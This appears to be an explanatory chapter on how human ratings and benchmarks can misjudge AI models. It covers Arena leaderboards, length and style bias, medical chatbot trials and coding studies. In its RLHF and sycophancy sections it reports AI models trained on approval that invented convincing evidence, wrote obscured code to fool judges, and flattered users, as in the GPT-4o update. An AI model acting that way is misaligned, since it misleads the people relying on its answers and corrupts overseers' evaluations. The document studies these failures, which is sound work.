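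In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare a machine translation system's output with human translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators judged fluency and adequacy (how well a translation conveyed the original).

| | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
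|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals preferred human translation on three of the four measures. On the fourth, adequacy in single sentences, they slightly preferred the machine, but the difference could easily have been chance. Expertise alone therefore wasn't always enough to reveal a difference. If a system translates the same name in three different ways across an article, even a skilled reader can't detect this from one sentence. Testing single sentences therefore explains part of what looked like a weakness in the crowd workers.

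The adequacy result for whole documents was also fairly close. Excluding ties, the professionals preferred the human translation in about 58% of 178 judgements. By Lee's rule, reliably detecting a preference of that size takes about 370 judgements, and an experiment with 178 would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using leading systems from a 2020 translation competition. Professional translators with access to the full documents marked individual errors and classified them by type and severity. They clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings in the competition. The professionals' expertise and more detailed procedure probably both contributed to the difference. Some automatic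 metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did, so when an automatic score and a human rating diverge, the human rating isn't always more reliable.

Literary prose can't be checked against a source the way a translation can. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and trained writers produce short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. 159 expert and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers gave mixed verdicts. If only lay readers had taken part, the results could have suggested that AI was already close to the trained writers.

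The researchers then trained ChatGPT further, or fine-tuned it, on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and by a smaller one for quality. Lay readers also shifted towards the AI's passages. The researchers attribute much of the reversal to fine-tuning removing habits such as clichés, which had counted against the earlier passages. The experts therefore had no fixed objection to machine writing, and the models had not reached a limit.

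There is some evidence from medicine that experts can run out of improvements to suggest. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) written by 262 physicians. In one experiment, physicians wrote their own answers, either unaided or after reading answers from OpenAI's models. The unaided physicians scored far lower than the models. Those who read the models' answers improved on the ones from 2024 models, but not on the ones from April 2025 models.

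This is a striking change in well under a year, but it concerns how well physicians write answers, not how well they judge them. Physicians don't normally write long replies to patients in a chat window. A model also graded the answers against rubrics that tend to reward covering many points, so an edit that made an answer clearer or kinder might not have raised its score. Physicians had also written the criteria that separated the better models from the worse ones. Someone who can't improve an answer in the time available may still be able to tell which of two answers is better, especially with a list of things to check.

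### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when the evaluator changes one part of the experiment and keeps the rest the same.

| Explanation | What the evaluator changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Too few judgements | The number of independent votes | A difference appears as the interval narrows |
| No room in the test | The prompts or the scale | The same judges begin to prefer the newer model |
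| Judges miss the difference | The judges, or their time and tools | Better-equipped judges prefer the newer model's answers to the same prompts |
| No improvement that people value | Any of these | The rating stays flat |

The number of votes is the easiest thing to check because it takes only arithmetic. If the confidence interval is wide, the evaluator can't yet tell whether there is a plateau. To check the test itself, the evaluator can compare the newest models directly instead of through an old baseline, and can look at results on hard prompts separately. The evaluator should choose those prompts before seeing the votes, because a search through dozens of categories will usually turn up one where the newer model seems to win.

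Checking the judges requires answers whose quality the evaluator already knows. One method is to plant errors, such as a wrong dose or a faulty line of code, in good answers and count how often judges prefer the original. Since guessing would give 50%, judges who choose the original 60% of the time are noticing only about a fifth of the errors. The planted errors need to be as subtle as those current models make. The deliberately bad articles in the GPT-3 study showed that readers were paying attention, but not that they could recognise a small improvement in a good article.

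Many experiments change the judges and the test together, which makes the results hard to interpret. *Studying the Frontier*, from LMArena (now Arena), recommends a leaderboard restricted to the hardest prompts from expert users for telling leading models apart. If the gaps between models are larger on that leaderboard, the cause may be the prompts, the users or both. An evaluator could find out by giving experts and ordinary users the same two sets of prompts, one easy and one hard, and comparing all four results.

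Arena's current results illustrate what this reasoning can establish without such an experiment. On the text leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,507 and Fable 5.2 scores 1,502. That 5-point lead is uncertain by about 10 points, so Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be more than 5 points ahead in everyday chat. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks AI agents on users' real coding work, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 107 points. The two boards use different settings for Opus 5.5, and Arena's agent rankings draw on users' behaviour as well as their stated preferences. Still, a lead that large makes it implausible that the two models are equally good at everything.

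A shortage of votes can't explain why such a lead is missing from the text leaderboard. The remaining explanations are that everyday questions don't draw on Fable 5.2's strengths, or that its answers are better in ways voters miss. If specialists compared the two models' answers to the same everyday questions, another even split would make the questions the likelier reason, while a preference for Fable 5.2 would suggest that voters had missed the difference.

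## What do people reward besides quality?

A judge who has to choose between two answers but can't tell which is more accurate may pick the one that is longer, better laid out, more confident or more flattering. Human ratings can therefore go up without the answers becoming more correct. Training a model on such ratings may make it better at winning approval than at doing the task.

### Confidence without accuracy

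Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and sets of instructions. A second group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusing to do the task lowered a text's rating the most. Factual errors and misstating information from the prompt lowered it much less.

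The researchers also varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

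Answers that seemed more assertive got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A good answer may deserve to sound confident, so this correlation doesn't prove bias. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although they admit those checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Asking people to rate accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of accuracy.

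A model can learn to sound confident without the knowledge to justify it. In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some said that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowd workers compared their imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

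The results were different on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model before and after training on two kinds of ChatGPT output.

| Model | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 20 |
| Trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
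| ChatGPT | 31 |

Training on the broad mix lowered the model's score but made its writing look much more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. That is almost as consistent as ChatGPT itself, which used a list again 83% of the time when it answered the same prompt twice. One of the imitation model's answers, about a machine learning method, had the same structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

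The crowd workers were partly right. The original models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitations usually stayed on task, a real improvement that these benchmarks didn't measure. Workers also gave higher ratings to imitations built on larger models, which scored better on the benchmarks too. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added more imitation data, and they barely reflected that the models knew far less than ChatGPT.

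### Separating style from the rest of the vote

Length and formatting are easier to measure than confidence, so evaluators can estimate how much they influence votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena did this, using a method it calls style control. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, the odds that A beats B depend only on the strengths of the two models. Style control adds a term for each of four style features:

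ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β values are the logarithms of the models' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The program fits all the β and γ values to the votes at once and ranks the models by β.

LMSYS divides each difference by the sum for the two answers and then rescales the result. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. This makes sense because voters are much more likely to notice a 20-token difference when it makes one answer twice as long as the other.

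Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the differences were rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time. That equals a lead of about 43 Elo points, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

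The correction moved several models a long way in the rankings of August 2024.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Correcting for length | Correcting for formatting | Correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small models shared sixth place. Afterwards, the small models ranked well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leading model kept its place, so style alone can't explain its lead.

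Formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than length did, even though the formatting coefficients are small. Heavily formatted answers are often long too. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because it then included some of the effect of length.

The same problem affects the whole method, because it uses votes on answers that also differed in other ways. A model that shows its working on a maths problem writes a longer answer and is more likely to be right. The fit may then attribute to length some votes that the model won by being correct. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

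Four features also can't cover everything people mean by style. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, so they extended the method to emojis and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Their version has the same weakness, since good answers may also tend to be more positive.

### Training a model to win approval

A reward model, like the one OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, can learn people's preference for long answers. A language model trained with it can then improve its score just by writing more.

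*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. In one experiment, which used human preferences among answers to general questions, training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 and increased the reward by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02, but that estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training overlapped in length. When the researchers kept the trained model closer to the original, more answers overlapped, and about 15% of the gain was unrelated to length.

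They also tried replacing the reward model with a rule that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The resulting model's answers beat the original model's 56% of the time, nearly matching the 58% for a model trained on the ordinary reward, even though they averaged only 118 tokens, about half the length of the other trained model's answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but these won only 48% of the time, so the judges can't have rewarded length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the model also learned to write more descriptively. The judges were language models standing in for people, and these models may have their own bias towards length, so the experiment is better evidence about reward models than about human taste.

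Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges to test what training on approval does. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A little arithmetic shows why approval can be misleading. If a share c of a model's answers is correct, and judges approve a share a of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

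Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and judges approve 70% of those. If training raises approval of the wrong answers from 40% to 65%, overall approval rises from 55% to 67.5%, even though the model is no more accurate.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one based on people's judgements of answers to these questions. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed each problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

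The researchers then paid 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge whether the outputs were correct. The judges didn't know which outputs came from the trained models. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that judges approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
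|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance after training.

The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so judges relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program that fooled its judges passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its faults were easier to find.

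When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause. The judges hadn't become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests for them.

The time limit probably matters a great deal for the questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take perhaps 15 minutes to read, so judges with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters. A similar experiment with a leading 2026 model and more time for judges would show how far the result still applies, but direct replications are hard to find.

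*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased the model's use of all four kinds of misleading language tracked, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). However, the experiment didn't measure whether people failed to notice the model's mistakes.

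### Correct answers that people can't check

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can judge its solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became mostly unintelligible.

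Researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution was valid. As the model trained, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. A benchmark that scored only final answers would have shown steady improvement, but a person asked to rate the solutions might reasonably have preferred the earlier, less accurate model.

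Kirchner and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the large model for solutions that a much smaller model could recognise as correct. They trained the small model on deliberately misleading solutions as well, so that it would be better at rejecting them. People found the large model's final solutions as easy to check as those it wrote at the start of training. The large model also became more accurate, but less so than the model trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

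Developers may be able to avoid some of this drawback by having the model reason in one place and write a clear explanation in another, as the researchers suggest. Many current reasoning models already write a separate answer for the user. It is harder to say whether people can now check those answers more easily, partly because researchers measure legibility in different ways. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies ask people, while others use an AI judge.

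### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

People can also reward an answer for validating their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared AI responses that validated people's views with responses that didn't. Participants rated the validating responses 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use that model again.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Participants discussed their opinions with an AI that had one of four personas, and rated how respectful it was on a five-point scale. The most flattering persona scored 4.47 and the objective one 3.66. The AI's ordinary manner wasn't rated significantly differently from either of the two flattering personas. The objective persona was also more likely to make people less confident in their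 opinions, which is usually unpleasant even though it may be useful when they are wrong.

Heavy flattery can backfire. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), responses seemed warmest when they were supportive but balanced. In most conditions, they seemed less warm when they were more flattering than that.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

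Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified flattery as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

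OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company later said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

User feedback after the launch helped OpenAI recognise the problem, so the timing of the feedback probably mattered more than whether it came from experts or users. A user may enjoy one compliment and give it a thumbs-up, but tire of an assistant that praises everything, or regret acting on its encouragement. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

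Following a tester's intuition is also a hard rule to apply. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that models often seem odd during development. If the company delayed every update that felt strange to someone, it would delay many good ones. OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

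### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users demanded the old model back. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, they complained about GPT-5's writing, and some said they had considered GPT-4o a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) reports that the company also began changing GPT-5's tone.

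Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had underestimated how much some of the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". This looks like a clear case of people preferring a model that scores lower on tests.

The evidence isn't that clear, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It removed the menu for choosing a model and introduced a router, a program that sent each prompt to one of several versions of GPT-5. Goldman (2025) attributes the anger to the router in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* adds that the change broke routines some people had carefully built around particular models. A user could have disliked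 these changes and still preferred GPT-5's answers in a blind test.

Protesters also aren't a random sample of users. If one user in a hundred had strongly preferred GPT-4o and the rest had mildly preferred GPT-5, OpenAI would still have received many complaints, but GPT-5 would have won a pairwise vote by a large margin. The vote wouldn't have recorded how strongly the minority preferred GPT-4o.

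The attachment lasted for at least some people. Users protested again when OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosts of a live podcast with Altman were receiving thousands of messages about it. Most people would get used to a new menu within six months, so the router can't explain all of the discontent.

### Llama 4 and the competition for votes

Public rankings give developers a reason to build models that voters will like. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The downloadable Maverick was a different version.

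After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

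Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the benchmark site didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But readers of the announcement could easily have assumed that the score applied to the model they could download.

The downloadable model did better on benchmarks than its place on the Arena might suggest. It ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's capability index at release, according to Epoch's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The Arena and the index include different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable. Still, Meta's two versions show how far post-training can change a model's popularity. It's unclear how much of the change was due to style, because the extra training may also have improved the content of the model's answers.

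*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how a company could test many private versions of a model on the Arena, publish the one that voters liked best and keep the other scores to itself. Its researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena and said that the site had shown one of them to voters unusually rarely.

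They also ran private tests themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of another scored 1059 and 1097. Judging from the published margins of error, the first gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The second is a little over twice its standard error, which suggests that voters really did prefer one version.

Arena replied that the simulated advantage depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It said it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It also promised to mark a new model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

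Arena's estimate is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by luck. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points above the average, a lead that new votes would remove.

A real difference in popularity would persist as new votes came in. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If it reliably picks the best, it will gain about 40 points over the average. Arena approves of this selection because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right if voters are rewarding better answers, but if the versions differ mainly in length and cheerfulness, the developer has found its most appealing style. Willison objects that the practice encourages companies to game the ranking, and that hiding the other scores deprives the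 public of useful information.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also argues that companies with more Arena data can train models to suit its voters. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have responded the same way.

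### When style is part of quality

Many users would object to treating length, layout and warmth as errors to be corrected. A numbered list is easier to follow while cooking, and a longer explanation may be what a student needs. Someone asking for advice after a bereavement has good reason to care about tone. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative. Removing a factor from the comparison as a confounder assumes that it isn't part of quality, and LMSYS says that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

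One way to decide whether a preference reflects quality is to ask whether people would keep it if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who chose an assertive answer would probably change their mind on learning that it gave the wrong dose of a medicine. Wen's judges were trying to identify correct answers, so they would have withdrawn their approval of the wrong ones if they had known. But a voter who finds a well-organised answer easier to read has no reason to change their vote on learning that formatting influenced it.

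Warmth and flattery are harder to classify. Many people who wanted GPT-4o back had used both models and had heard OpenAI's case for GPT-5, so they weren't simply misinformed. They might still have been relying on a model that was bad for them, as OpenAI feared with the April update. People also want different things from the same product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

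A style-controlled ranking is therefore most useful alongside the ordinary one. The ordinary ranking better predicts which model people will choose. The style-controlled ranking estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and layout, which is more relevant to a developer who plans to set the format. Neither ranking corrects for confident mistakes, so an evaluator who wants to find those has to check the answers.

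## Why can a high benchmark score fail to help users?

A benchmark that checks answers against a key isn't affected by the length, confidence and flattery that can win votes, but it can still overstate how much a model helps people. To benefit from a correct answer, a user has to give the model the right information, recognise that the answer is good and be able to use it without much extra work, and most benchmarks test none of this. In medicine and programming, researchers have found models that score well when tested alone but help people much less than their scores suggest, and sometimes not at all.

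### Medical advice that got lost in conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a health problem and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario could indicate.

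The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
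|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition roughly 47% of the time, compared with about a third for chatbot users, so its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right level of care at most about 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

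About 26 points of the fall came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

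The rest of the fall, at least 34 points, happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants ended up naming an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions.

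The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that listed five possibilities would have more chances than a person who named one. The models were also much weaker at choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient. Even when tested without users, they were right only 56.3% of the time, so many people would still have received the wrong advice if they and the model had communicated perfectly.

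A standard medical test would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%. Across scenarios, the models' scores were largely unrelated to users' success rates. This comparison is rough because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain).

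Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would perform. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, telling it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and struggled with different scenarios. Their choices about the level of care only weakly predicted people's choices. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Ten runs of the same program probably don't reproduce the differences in what real people notice, mention and believe.

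All three chatbots used models from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated cases. Both recognised all five emergencies, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker underrated one. But the cases were written and no members of the public took part, so the results are little evidence of what happens when a worried person has to describe the symptoms. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, and their evidence came mainly from people's own reports.

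A newer model could plausibly reduce both losses by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, and by making clear which of its suggestions is most likely. But more medical knowledge may not be enough, even when the user is an expert. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and worse than the AI alone.

### Code that passes its tests

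SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark then runs tests that failed because of the problem and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

METR (2026) studied whether patches that pass the tests are good enough to use. It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI patches for three of these projects. The tests had been passed by 265 of the patches. The patches came from five models, of which Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the newest, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

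The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. This time they accepted only 68%, so some rejections reflect chance or changing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. Its published averages imply that maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or about 55% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore reject nearly half of these patches for reasons other than chance or changing standards.

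The adjustment is valid only if noise affects human and AI patches equally. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison. But METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejected patches failed to fix the underlying problem, so the maintainers weren't objecting only to style.

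A wrong patch can pass because tests check only a few cases. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the test uses 29 February 2024. A patch that handles only 2024 will pass, but the program will crash again in 2028. Poor code quality is even harder to test for. Many of a project's conventions may exist only as habits its regular contributors share, and running the code won't show whether people will be able to understand it later.

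Test results and maintainers' judgements sometimes differed on which new models were an improvement. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of the additional passing patches were correct but badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more problems than Claude 4 Opus, but its code was better. The test scores didn't reflect most of what the maintainers cared about.

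Each of these models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements was widening.

### Developers who felt faster

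Users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

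The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers could estimate time reasonably well in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. The effect of AI is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and has to imagine the alternative. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

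Part of the cost was checking. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. A simple calculation shows how such costs can cancel out the benefit of a fairly capable tool:

time saved = T − (time spent prompting and checking) − (1 − a) × T

Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, and using an AI tool takes 25 minutes of prompting and checking. If the tool's output is unusable, the developer still has to do the task by hand. A tool that produces usable output 90% of the time saves 29 minutes on average, and one that succeeds half the time saves five. One that succeeds 40% of the time adds a minute on average. A benchmark would report the success rates but leave out the time spent prompting and checking.

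METR (2025) considered the developers' misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The slowdown depended partly on the setting, since people who have worked on a project for years have less to gain from help, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of it. It is also out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported these results the following February:

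| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

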